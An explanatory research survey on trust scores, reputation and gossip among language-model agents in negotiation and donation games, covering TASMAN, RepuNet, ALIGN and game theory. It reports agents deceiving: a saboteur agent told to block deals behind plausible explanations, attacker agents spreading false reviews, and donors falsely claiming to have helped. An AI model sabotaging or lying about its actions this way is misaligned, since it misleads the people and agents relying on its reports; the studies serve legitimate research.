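Five parties negotiate over a public project, such as a network of small freight depots in Chicago. A logistics company, the city's transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board must agree on five issues with four options each. Each party has private scores for the options and a private payoff if there is no deal (its BATNA). The parties take turns proposing a complete package, and the others vote on it simultaneously and explain their votes publicly.

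A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own. The game ends when a deal passes or after 15 rounds. One party, the aviation board in this example, secretly does best if no deal passes. It is told to keep its explanations plausible and that its vote matters only when it decides the outcome.

The same parties play 20 games in a row, each with new payoffs. The agents don't see transcripts of earlier games, so they carry forward only their trust scores. In every game, at least seven of the 1,024 packages are better than no deal for all four honest parties, who can pass any of these without the saboteur.

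Each honest agent is either a "general" agent or a hard bargainer. General agents are instructed to take any reasonable deal that clears their BATNA, while hard bargainers are instructed to reject a deal that barely clears it unless they have good evidence that these particular parties won't offer more. Trust scores can supply some of that evidence, so hard bargainers have a reason to use them. One setting has two hard bargainers and two general agents, and the other has one hard bargainer and three general agents. The payoffs also differ between the settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a hard bargainer with a general agent.

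Sarker and colleagues tested six model configurations and repeated each 20-game series ten times, giving 200 games per condition. They focus on two 2025 models with reasoning on, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini already agreed in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. The two configurations without reasoning often accepted deals worth less to them than no deal. In most runs, all five parties used the same model.

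### Three ways to judge a counterpart

The beta method relies on the model to classify conduct in the record as good or bad. For example, a party earns a good observation by accepting an offer that meets its stated conditions, and a bad one by raising a new objection without explanation after the others have dealt with its first. Rejecting a deal doesn't by itself count against a party, which protects honest parties that hold firm.

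With the rubric, the model calculates five measures from the votes and proposals:

- how often the party voted no when a proposal failed by a single vote
- how many of the others accepted the party's own proposals
- how often it rejected a deal that few others rejected
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The model chooses how much weight to give each measure, combines them into an obstruction score between 0 and 1, and subtracts that from 1 to get a signal $z$. Only the last measure requires the model to interpret what a party said, but on the others, an honest party that rejects a bad deal can look the same as a saboteur.

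With free-form judgement, the model picks its own criteria and chooses $z$ directly. In Gemini's and Grok's self-reported weights, consistency and willingness to compromise together made up about three quarters of the total, and obstruction at most 3.3%.

The rubric and free-form methods both update the score with a moving average:

$$\text{trust} \leftarrow 0.7 \times \text{trust} + 0.3 \times z$$

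A signal of 0.25 in two successive games lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.43 and then to 0.37, almost the same as in the beta example. The methods differ more after many games, when the latest game has a weight of only about a twelfth in the beta system but still 0.3 in the moving average.

### Detecting the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count the saboteur as detected when an honest agent scores it lower than every other counterpart. An agent that ranked its four counterparts at random would do this 25% of the time. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents detected the saboteur in at least 82.5% of assessments with every method.

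Over all 20 games in the setting with two hard bargainers, the best method for detecting the saboteur depended on the model. For Gemini, free-form judgement was best, detecting the saboteur about 98% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the rubric. For Grok, the rubric was best at 96% to 97%, compared with 75% to 89% for free-form judgement. The beta system came second for both models, at 89.5% to 95.4%.

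Sarker and colleagues conclude that the beta system is reliable in every condition. This holds for the two models they focus on, but not for Grok without reasoning, where the beta system's rate fell to 74.4% and both other methods did better. The beta system still looks like the safest choice for an untested model, because its lowest rate across all six configurations was well above the lowest for the rubric (53.6%) and for free-form judgement (47.5%).

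Agents can correctly rank a saboteur below honest parties and still judge it only mildly. With the beta system, honest parties ended with scores of 0.75 to 0.80, but the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's score. The agents recorded plenty of good conduct by honest parties and much less bad conduct by the saboteur. With free-form judgement, Gemini lowered the saboteur's score to about 0.2. Grok, using the same method with no guidance, raised everyone's score, including the saboteur's, to 0.62.

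The ambiguity of the word "trust" may have caused some of this. When Grok agents made free-form judgements with guidance, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while general agents gave it 0.31. In their private notes, hard bargainers often treated constant refusal as a sign that the party was predictable and therefore reliable, whereas general agents treated it as unwillingness to cooperate. This difference largely disappeared with the rubric and the beta system, which give all agents the same definition of trust.

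In mixed games with free-form judgement and guidance, both models found a Grok saboteur harder to detect than a Gemini one.

### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues then tested how the agents used their scores. In the scores-only condition, the agents saw their scores and a general definition of trust. In the guided condition, they also got advice on using the scores. They were told that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a distrusted party to stop blocking may leave them worse off than settling with the rest. Proposers were told to treat such a party's vote as lost and satisfy everyone else.

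The guided agents might also have formed better scores, since their games went differently. To rule this out, Sarker and colleagues added a replay condition for Grok that gave guided agents the scores unguided agents had formed.

The trust–agreement gap is the agreement rate that agents lose by not using their trust scores as well as they could:

$$\Delta = \sup_{I'} \alpha(I') - \alpha(I)$$

Here $\alpha(I)$ is the agreement rate under the agents' current instruction $I$ on using trust, which may be empty. The first term is the highest rate the same model could reach with the same scores under any such instruction $I'$. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises the rate, the gap is at least as large as the increase.

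The table shows Grok's agreement rates in the setting with one hard bargainer.

| How agents formed scores | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | Scores formed with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form judgement | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With the beta scores, guidance alone raised agreement from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap is at least 30.5 points. The unguided agents had correctly identified the saboteur in at least 91% of assessments. Letting guided agents form their own scores made no further reliable difference.

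Most of the evidence for a gap comes from this setting. With two hard bargainers, guidance on the same scores raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

### Fixed and random scores

Sarker and colleagues used two controls to test whether guidance worked only by making the agents more willing to settle. In one, guided agents saw a score of 0.5 for every counterpart in every game. In the other, they saw new random scores before each game.

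| Agreement rate | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Guidance, all scores 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Guidance, random scores | 46.5% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Guidance, free-form scores | 47.0% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |

Fixed scores lowered agreement in three of the four cases. A hard bargainer waiting for evidence about its counterparts gets none from identical scores, and the guidance may even have drawn attention to that. Random scores were not reliably better than no scores. With one hard bargainer, real scores clearly raised agreement compared with random ones, by 19 points for Gemini and 13 for Grok, so the information in the scores matters, at least in that setting.

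The information in the scores explains only part of the 30.5-point gap, however. With one hard bargainer, Grok agreed in 35.5% of games when it had real beta scores but no guidance, and in 66.0% when it had both. With guidance and a fixed score of 0.5 for everyone, it agreed in 49.0%, a gain of 13.5 points over real scores without guidance. The remaining 17 points depend on what the scores reveal, or 10.5 points if the baseline is random scores instead of fixed ones.

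Grok also agreed more often with no trust scores (45.5%) than with beta scores and no guidance (35.5%). That drop may be chance, but if it is real, the guidance partly just offset the harm of showing the scores without explanation. Comparing no scores with scores plus guidance therefore gives a fairer estimate of what trust adds for Grok. With free-form judgement, this improvement was 12 points in the setting with two hard bargainers and 23 in the other.

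### Accurate scores that Gemini didn't use

With free-form judgement, Gemini detected the saboteur more reliably than Grok but gained less from it. Its agreement rate didn't change with two hard bargainers and rose by 16 points with one. Guidance made no reliable difference for Gemini with any method.

The agents' private reasoning suggests why. Sarker and colleagues examined it in cases where rejections by a hard bargainer and the saboteur blocked a deal that all the honest parties could have accepted. Gemini ignored its trust scores or set them aside in 74% to 94% of these cases, often because it was playing a hard bargainer and thought it had to hold out. Grok did so in 10% to 16%.

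This is a version of the belief–action gap, though Sarker and colleagues measure it by how often the parties agree, not by one agent's payoff. The two measures can differ because holding out may win a party better terms even as it makes agreement less likely. Here the honest parties as a group gained from agreeing. When Grok's agreement rate rose by 23 points, the honest parties' average payoff above no deal rose by more than 40%.

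### Rejecting a deal because it will fail anyway

Many of the failed games came close to agreement. In games with two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90% of Gemini's failures included an honest proposal that cleared every honest party's BATNA but failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%.

Some of these voters thought the deal was already lost because they expected the party they distrusted to reject it. One agent concluded that this meant "failure regardless of my vote". The prediction was sensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A deal can survive one rejection, so if the saboteur rejects it, every honest party has to accept and each honest vote is decisive. The more certain a voter is that the saboteur will reject, the more its own vote matters. The hard bargainers whose votes defeated these deals recognised this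 in only 0.8% of cases.

Other voters were holding out for better deals. One rejected a deal worth 77 points to it because it hoped for one worth 92. If ending without a deal is worth 67 points to that voter, rejecting the 77 makes sense only if the chance of getting the 92 is above 40%. The voter was probably too optimistic, because agents with scores and no guidance reached any deal in only 41% to 53% of games in this setting.

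Guidance helped Grok with both problems. In the replay condition, its hard bargainers rejected fewer of the deals that cleared their BATNA, and when they settled, they more often cited the saboteur's continued blocking as the reason (62% of the time, up from 35%). Trust scores also led proposers to build more packages that didn't need the saboteur's vote. Proposers did this deliberately in at most 13% of proposals without trust scores, 19% to 37% with scores only, and 41% to 52% with guidance.

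Low trust also led agents to reject acceptable offers because of who made them. When a deal cleared the voter's BATNA, agents accepted it 46% to 58% of the time from a proposer they scored above 0.55, and 19% to 42% of the time from one they scored below 0.45. Such caution makes sense in TRAVOS, where the other party may break the contract. In TASMAN, an accepted deal pays out automatically, so it is worth the same whoever proposed it. A voter might reasonably expect a better offer from someone else. But most of the distrusted proposals came from the saboteur, whose goal was to make every deal fail, so rejecting an acceptable one served that goal.

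### Counterparts that change

TASMAN's saboteur keeps the same name and aim for all 20 games, so a long memory may look more useful there than it would elsewhere. Sarker and colleagues recalculated the beta scores with other forgetting factors, and 0.9 gave the highest detection rate. A party that behaved well for ten games and then began sabotaging would be a harder test. If every observation before the change was good and every one after it was bad, the beta score would take five games to fall below 0.5. The moving average would take two, but it would also lower an honest party's score more after one bad game.

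A party can also escape its record by changing its name. Jøsang and Ismail recognised this problem and assumed that some other system would verify identities. The lower a saboteur's score, the more it gains from a new name. With Gemini's free-form judgement, the saboteur's score would rise from about 0.2 to 0.5. With the beta system, the saboteur would gain almost nothing, because its score was already close to a stranger's.

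If there were a second saboteur, accurate trust scores would not be enough to secure a deal. Two rejections defeat a proposal under TASMAN's voting rule, so the two saboteurs could block every proposal even if all the honest parties knew who they were. The honest parties would need to change the voting rule or exclude one of the saboteurs, and TASMAN's agents can't do either.

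## Reputation passed between agents by gossip and records

A buyer's trust score for a supplier can protect other customers only if the buyer shares what it knows. Biologists call cooperation that depends on such shared information indirect reciprocity. Agents help those with a record of helping others, and expect someone other than the recipient to help them in return.

### The donation game

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. A donor can give up an amount $c$ so that a recipient gains a larger amount $b$. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't repay the donor. Refusing is better for the donor unless later donors hear about it.

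Suppose each agent is a donor and a recipient equally often, and donors help everyone except those they know have refused before. Let $q$ be the chance that a donor knows its recipient's record. Over one turn in each role, an agent that always helps earns $b - c$, and an agent that always refuses earns $(1-q)b$. Helping is better when

$$b - c > (1-q)b, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

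If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 5, the helper earns 4. The refuser earns 4.5 if 10% of donors know its record, 4 if 20% do, and 2.5 if half do. Helping therefore earns more than refusing once more than 20% of donors know the refuser's record. This threshold is low because $c$ is small compared with $b$. If a supplier could save 8 by delivering poor parts and gains 10 whenever a customer trusts it, it has a reason to deliver good parts only if more than 80% of customers know its record.

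An agent also bears the cost of helping before it receives the benefit. If it values a payoff in the next round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the same payoff now, the condition becomes $\gamma q > c/b$. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the argument for helping fails if the agents know which round is the last.

### Refusing to help a cheat

If a record lists only who refused to help, agents who rely on it can punish the wrong agents. Suppose Ben refuses to help someone without a good reason. Carla then meets Ben, knows his record and refuses to help him because of it. The record now shows one refusal for each of them, so the next agent who could help Carla refuses, even though refusals like hers discourage cheating.

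Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced this rule, called image scoring, in 1998. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later theorists found it unstable and looked for rules that also depend on the recipient's standing. The table shows how a donor is judged under four rules.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
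|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found could keep cooperation stable. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), under all eight, helping a good recipient earns approval and refusing one earns disapproval, whatever the donor's own standing. A good donor also stays in good standing after refusing a bad recipient. Some of the eight judge good and bad donors differently, but the two in the table don't.

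The difference matters most when agents make mistakes. Let $u_x$ be the chance that a donor tries to help and fails, and $u_a$ the chance that the community records the wrong judgement. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) derives the long-run share $g$ of agents in good standing when everyone uses stern judging and helps only good recipients:

$$g = gA + (1-g)(1-u_a), \qquad A = (1-u_x)(1-u_a) + u_x u_a$$

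The first term covers donors who meet a good recipient and try to help. The second covers donors who meet a bad recipient and refuse, which earns them a good label unless the community makes a recording error. Under image scoring, a refusal earns a good label only by mistake, so the second term becomes $(1-g)u_a$.

If both error rates are 2%, 96% of agents are in good standing under stern judging and 34% under image scoring. Under image scoring, an accidental refusal leads others to refuse the agent responsible, and they then lose their own good standing. Simple standing also gives 96%, because it differs from stern judging only in how it judges donors who help a bad recipient, and these donors never do that.

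*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked many models to judge decisions to help or refuse recipients with good or bad reputations. All of them except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one, but their judgements of conduct towards bad recipients varied widely. In a community of agents built on different models, one witness might therefore praise a justified refusal to help a bad recipient while another criticises it.

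### From central records to RepuNet

In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave language model agents playing donation games access to a central record. They showed that cooperation could emerge through cultural evolution, in which later agents inherit strategies from earlier ones. Their results depended on favourable starting conditions and covered only a few models. The games also had a fixed length, so purely self-interested agents had no reason to cooperate.

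In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the central record with reputations that the agents form themselves. In their system, RepuNet, two agents play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each then writes a short description of the other's reputation, with a score from −1 to 1, and revises a description of its own reputation. Each also decides whether to stay connected to the other for future games.

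An agent that feels strongly about an encounter can gossip about it to a listener of its choice. The listener summarises the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, based on the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip proved unreliable. It then updates its view of the agent being discussed and may cut its connection to that agent. The listener can't connect to an agent it has never met, even after hearing good gossip about it.

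Ren and colleagues ran three scenarios with 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini. The agents chose whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whether to take part in an energy-saving programme, and whether to share the proceeds as promised in an investment game. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
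|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a large difference, and the prisoner's dilemma results were similar with Qwen3 Plus (95% with RepuNet, 10% without) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% and 25%). But once agents kept reputations from their own encounters, gossip added only 2 to 4 points, which could be chance. Agents in RepuNet can meet the same partner again, so most of the benefit probably came from remembering direct experience and choosing partners accordingly, which is closer to a private trust score than to indirect reciprocity.

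The agents' gossip may also have been too favorable to help them decide whom to avoid. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of it was positive, and the agents that others discussed most tended to have the best reputations. Ren and colleagues note that people behave differently.

In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma experiment, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as rational and self-interested. Cooperation fell to 9% without reputations, so the altruists weren't enough to sustain it alone. With RepuNet, cooperation averaged 93%. If every agent counts equally in that average, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. However, the experiment can't show whether cooperation would have started without any altruists.

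### ALIGN: gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed the altruists and the repeated meetings. They tell every agent in their system, ALIGN, to care only about its own long-run payoff. Nine agents play 36 rounds of the donation game with $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, so each pair meets once and each agent is the donor four times.

In each round, the donor reads its own memory and a public log of messages about past donors, then chooses whether to help and gives a short justification. Only the recipient sees the choice. The recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and adds a message of up to 150 words to the public log. Both agents also write a reflection on how to increase their payoff and add it to their private memories.

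The donor learns from its prompt that the recipient will publish a permanent message that may affect how others treat the donor later, so the agents don't have to discover for themselves that reputation matters. But the prompt contains no instruction to cooperate.

If all donors help only those in good standing, an agent that always helps alternates between paying $c$ and receiving $b$. The value of this, starting with a turn as donor, is

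$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

An agent that refuses and gets no further help earns 0, so helping is worthwhile if $\gamma \ge c/b$, which is 0.2 here. This is the earlier condition with $q = 1$, because every agent can read the log. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the value of helping is 2, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ it is about −0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight model configurations, each over five runs. The table shows how often donors helped. In the first two columns, the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely and $\gamma$ was 0.99. The other two show the results with gossip when the agents knew which round was the last, and when they cared very little about the future.

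| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
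| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Gossip raised cooperation with every model. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini followed the theory almost exactly, helping only when a good reputation was worth what they gave up by helping. GPT-4o mini helped nearly every time in all three gossip conditions, so we can infer little from its 99% rate about whether it took the incentives into account.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. They class the first four models in the table as chat models and the rest as reasoning models, but the results only partly fit this division. DeepSeek without reasoning followed the incentives fairly well, and Kimi helped about half the time when it should always have refused.

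ALIGN has no altruists, but chance events can still decide whether cooperation starts. Universal refusal is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to help. Qwen's average of 69% has a standard error of 24 points, so large that some runs must have been close to full cooperation and others close to none.

The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation has a gap, which is the same problem that image scoring has. In the proof's strategy, donors refuse anyone with a reported refusal, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. A donor that refuses a cheat therefore gets a bad report itself. It would do better to give the cheat 1 unit and stay in good standing, so the strategy isn't stable as written. A rule that excuses justified refusals would close the gap, and agents could apply it by looking up the recipient's record in the same log.

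One experiment avoids this problem by design. Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always refused to help, and the others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals built up. But the greedy agent never wrote messages, so no agent got a bad report for refusing to help it.

### Can agents learn this instead of being told?

A language model's training data already includes a great deal about gossip and reputation. Lin and colleagues instead used small neural networks without this knowledge, and trained one to join a group of agents with fixed behaviour. Donors could give any amount between 0 and 1, and recipients reported on them with a number in the same range.

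Such an agent has trouble learning that generosity pays, because the reward arrives late and from someone else. Ordinary training methods try different actions and see which ones are followed by higher payoffs, but they find it hard to connect a gift with a benefit several rounds later. Lin and colleagues' method calculates the connection. Along the shortest path, giving slightly more changes the agent's payoff by

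$$-c + b \cdot \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma} \cdot \frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}$$

per unit given. Here $a$ is the agent's gift, $\sigma$ is the recipient's report, $s$ is the agent's reputation score and $a'$ is what the next donor gives it. If these three rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, an extra unit returns $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$ for a cost of 1, so the agent should give more. The full method adds up the effects along longer paths too, such as when the agent's report on one partner changes how that partner treats others.

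The agent doesn't know what rules the other agents follow, so it uses public observations to model how each one gives and reports. In the main test, one of its two partners gave more when both sides had good reputations, and the other never gave anything. The agent learned whom to help and whom to praise, and earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Agents trained with the standard methods learned to treat everyone alike.

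When partners could never meet again, as in ALIGN, the payoff fell to 79%. The agent still varied its gifts according to reputation, but gave the same report about every partner. That makes sense, because a report on someone you won't meet again has little effect on your own payoff.

This is good evidence that one agent can learn to adapt to an established reputation system. But the partners' rules never changed, so it doesn't show that a group of learners would create one. The experiments also haven't yet shown that the method works for training language models.

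### False gossip

ALIGN's agents sometimes wrote false reports without being told to. In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recipient praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, a Qwen3 recipient condemned a donor who had helped, and it advised others to refuse that donor. These look like errors, because a recipient's message has no effect on its own payoff in this game.

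Zhu and colleagues also planted two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. These ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping the attackers.

Cooperation suffered more when donors reported on themselves. It fell from 69% to 0% for Qwen3, from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 73% to 22% for Kimi. Llama's reports were true in only 15% of rounds, the same share in which it helped, as would happen if it claimed to have helped every time. The other five models still cooperated at least 71% of the time, and DeepSeek with reasoning always helped and always told the truth.

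One Qwen3 donor correctly predicted that the recipient would truthfully report a refusal, but it still refused and claimed to have helped. It reasoned that nobody could punish it because there were no records yet, even though the recipient's report was about to create one.

There is only weak evidence that richer messages make lies easier to detect than simple ratings do. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. Cooperation recovered to 99% once everyone knew that 1 meant approval. Four other models cooperated less with agreed ratings than with messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that ratings can't fully replace language. But with only five runs each, all four differences could plausibly be due to chance.

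A buyer may have a reason to lie about a supplier. It could threaten a bad review to get a discount, or criticise a good supplier to keep other buyers away from its limited stock. ALIGN's attackers followed a script, so they don't show whether language models would think of such tactics or how well other models would resist them.

### Disagreement between private assessments

Even honest agents can end up with different views of each other. Suppose Dana thinks Ben is in bad standing and Erik thinks he is in good standing. If Dana refuses to help Ben, she considers her refusal justified, but Erik sees her refuse a good recipient and now thinks badly of her. They now disagree about Dana as well as Ben, and the disagreement will spread further when others decide whether to help her. The earlier calculation of 96% for stern judging relies on the assumption that everyone agrees on each agent's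 standing.

ALIGN reduces this problem by giving every agent the same log, although each agent still interprets it separately. In RepuNet, each agent forms its own view of every other agent's reputation, so opinions can diverge. Ren and colleagues found that agents with better reputations cooperated more, but this doesn't show how much the agents disagreed about each other's reputations.

### New names and shared names

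A record of past conduct is useful only if it stays linked to the agent responsible. In ALIGN and RepuNet, every agent keeps one name and one memory throughout, so neither experiment tests what happens when that link is lost. The donation game gives some idea of the likely effects.

No agent in ALIGN had a record at the start, yet some models helped nearly every time, so their agents must have been willing to help strangers. If an agent could take a new name after each refusal, it would keep receiving 5 units as a stranger and never pay 1 unit as a donor. To remove this incentive, a new name would have to cost more than the 1 unit that each refusal saves. Donors could instead refuse to help any stranger who had not yet helped someone, but then cooperation could never start in a group where everyone is new.

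A company might run many copies of a negotiating agent under its own name, each with a separate memory. Counterparts could then retaliate against one copy for a violation by another, even if the first copy has no memory of it. A copy also can't predict how a counterpart will treat it unless its designer lets it read the full record of what all the copies did under the company's name.

A shared name can also weaken each copy's reason to behave well. Suppose $n$ copies share a name, and the chance that donors help any of them equals the fraction of the copies that helped on their last turn. Refusing once saves a copy 1 but lowers that chance by $1/n$, which reduces the copy's expected payoff on its next turn as recipient by $5/n$. A copy that cares only about its own payoff therefore gains by refusing if there are more than five copies. The copies together lose 5 from the refusal, more than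 the 1 it saves, so the company would want every copy to help. With more than five copies, the record deters a refusal only if the deciding copy counts the others' losses.

### From donations to negotiation

Zhu and colleagues' market experiment comes closer to a negotiation. Six sellers each chose whether to supply high or low quality, and six buyers could buy an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one or nothing. Low quality saved the seller 1 unit on each sale. Buyers could then publish reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. Sellers run by GPT-4o mini supplied high quality only 13% of the time even with reviews.

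Results from the donation game didn't always carry over to this market. Without gossip, o4-mini never helped in the donation game, but without reviews its sellers still supplied high quality 82% of the time, although this reduced their profit and future buyers wouldn't know about it. An agent's conduct in one game is therefore a poor guide to its conduct in another, even when the incentives are similar. Perhaps the model treats cheating a customer differently from refusing to donate.

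The market also leaves out bargaining, since prices were fixed, and each buyer learned the quality straight after the sale. In a real contract, a late delivery might be caused by the supplier, a port strike or the buyer's own change of plan, and the two sides may disagree about which. Buyers may also leave bad reviews for conduct that isn't a violation, such as holding out for a high price, and an agent that values its reputation may then concede too much to avoid a complaint.

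Reputation also can't deter an agent from violating the last deal it expects to make, as the drop in o4-mini's cooperation from 98% to 2% shows. Deterring that violation requires something like the contracts and mediators that CoopEval compares with reputation.

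## Expecting retaliation and keeping agreements

A supplier that nobody reviews may still deliver what it promised, because it expects the buyer to stop ordering if it doesn't. This deters cheating only if the supplier expects the lost orders to cost it more than it would gain by cheating. The expected cost depends on how likely the supplier thinks the buyer is to retaliate and how much business the two would otherwise have done.

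### When the threat is strong enough

In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. After each round, another follows with probability $d$. Suppose both players have cooperated so far. The agent believes there is a probability $q$ that its counterpart will answer a violation by defecting in every later round, as grim trigger does, and that otherwise the counterpart will keep cooperating whatever happens.

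Suppose the agent is thinking of defecting once and then cooperating again if the counterpart lets it pass. It gains 1 in the current round. If the counterpart punishes, both players defect from then on, and the agent gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. On average there are $d/(1-d)$ later rounds, so the threat deters a single violation if

$$q \cdot \frac{d}{1-d} \ge 1$$

This assumes that the agent learns before its next move whether the counterpart is punishing it. Otherwise it might cooperate against a defector for one round and get 0, which would make the violation less attractive.

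An agent that meets no punishment may prefer to keep defecting and collect 3 in every round. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as this if

$$\frac{2}{1-d} \ge 3 + \frac{d}{1-d}\left[q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 3\right], \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q \cdot d \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

If $q$ is 0.6, the threat deters a single violation when $d$ is at least 0.625, but it deters continued exploitation only when $d$ is at least 0.83. CoopEval uses a $d$ of 0.8, which is between these thresholds, so an agent that believes $q$ is 0.6 would expect to lose 1.4 points by defecting once but gain 0.2 by defecting for the rest of the game.

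| Chance of another round | Average length | Lowest $q$ that deters a single violation | Lowest $q$ that deters continued exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 rounds | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.01 | 0.51 |

In a long relationship, even a small perceived chance of retaliation is enough to deter an agent from a single violation. But an agent is deterred from continued exploitation only if it thinks retaliation is more likely than not, however long the game, because a longer future also increases the gain from exploiting a counterpart that doesn't punish.

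An agent learns nothing about $q$ from unbroken cooperation, so it has to judge $q$ from other evidence, such as what the counterpart has threatened, how the counterpart treats others, or what the agent itself would do in the same position.

### The last round

In a round that both players know to be the last, $d$ is 0, so no value of $q$ can deter a violation. As explained earlier, cooperation then unravels back to the first round.

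People often cooperate in games of known length anyway. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that this can be rational if one player is slightly unsure what type of player the other is. Suppose a supplier cares only about its own payoff, but the buyer thinks there is a small chance $p$ that the supplier can only play tit-for-tat, copying the buyer's last move.

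If the supplier defects while the buyer is cooperating, both players then know that the supplier is calculating its own advantage. The argument from the last round applies, and they defect for the rest of the game. If the supplier keeps copying the buyer instead, the buyer still has reason to think that the supplier will reward cooperation and punish defection. While many rounds remain, the supplier gains more by keeping the buyer in doubt than by defecting once.

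Kreps and colleagues work out how many rounds are enough. They use a scale on which mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, with $a$ for a lone defector's payoff and $b$ for a lone cooperator's. The supplier is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

$$\frac{2a - 4b + 2p}{p}$$

Subtracting 1 from each of CoopEval's payoffs puts them on this scale, with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. The expression then becomes $8/p + 2$. If the buyer's doubt is 5%, it equals 162 rounds, so in a 200-round game the supplier plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 38. Kreps and colleagues point out that the bound is loose. In one of their examples, it allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one.

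The agreement can hold even when the buyer knows that the supplier is calculating, as long as the supplier isn't sure that the buyer knows. The supplier will then go on acting like a tit-for-tat player in the hope of deceiving the buyer, and the buyer will act as if deceived because it also gains from the cooperation. So the agreement depends on a second-order belief, namely what the supplier thinks the buyer believes.

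Not every doubt has this effect. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that their opponent might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player has this suspicion, both still defect throughout. If both have it, they may cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to do so.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat version in an experiment with people and found that it predicted their behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible when there is a very small amount of uncertainty about the number of rounds, or about whether the other player knows it.

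In ALIGN, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model almost never helped when the last round was known, as if they had no doubt that all the other agents would also reason backwards from the end.

### ContractSim: signing a contract and carrying it out

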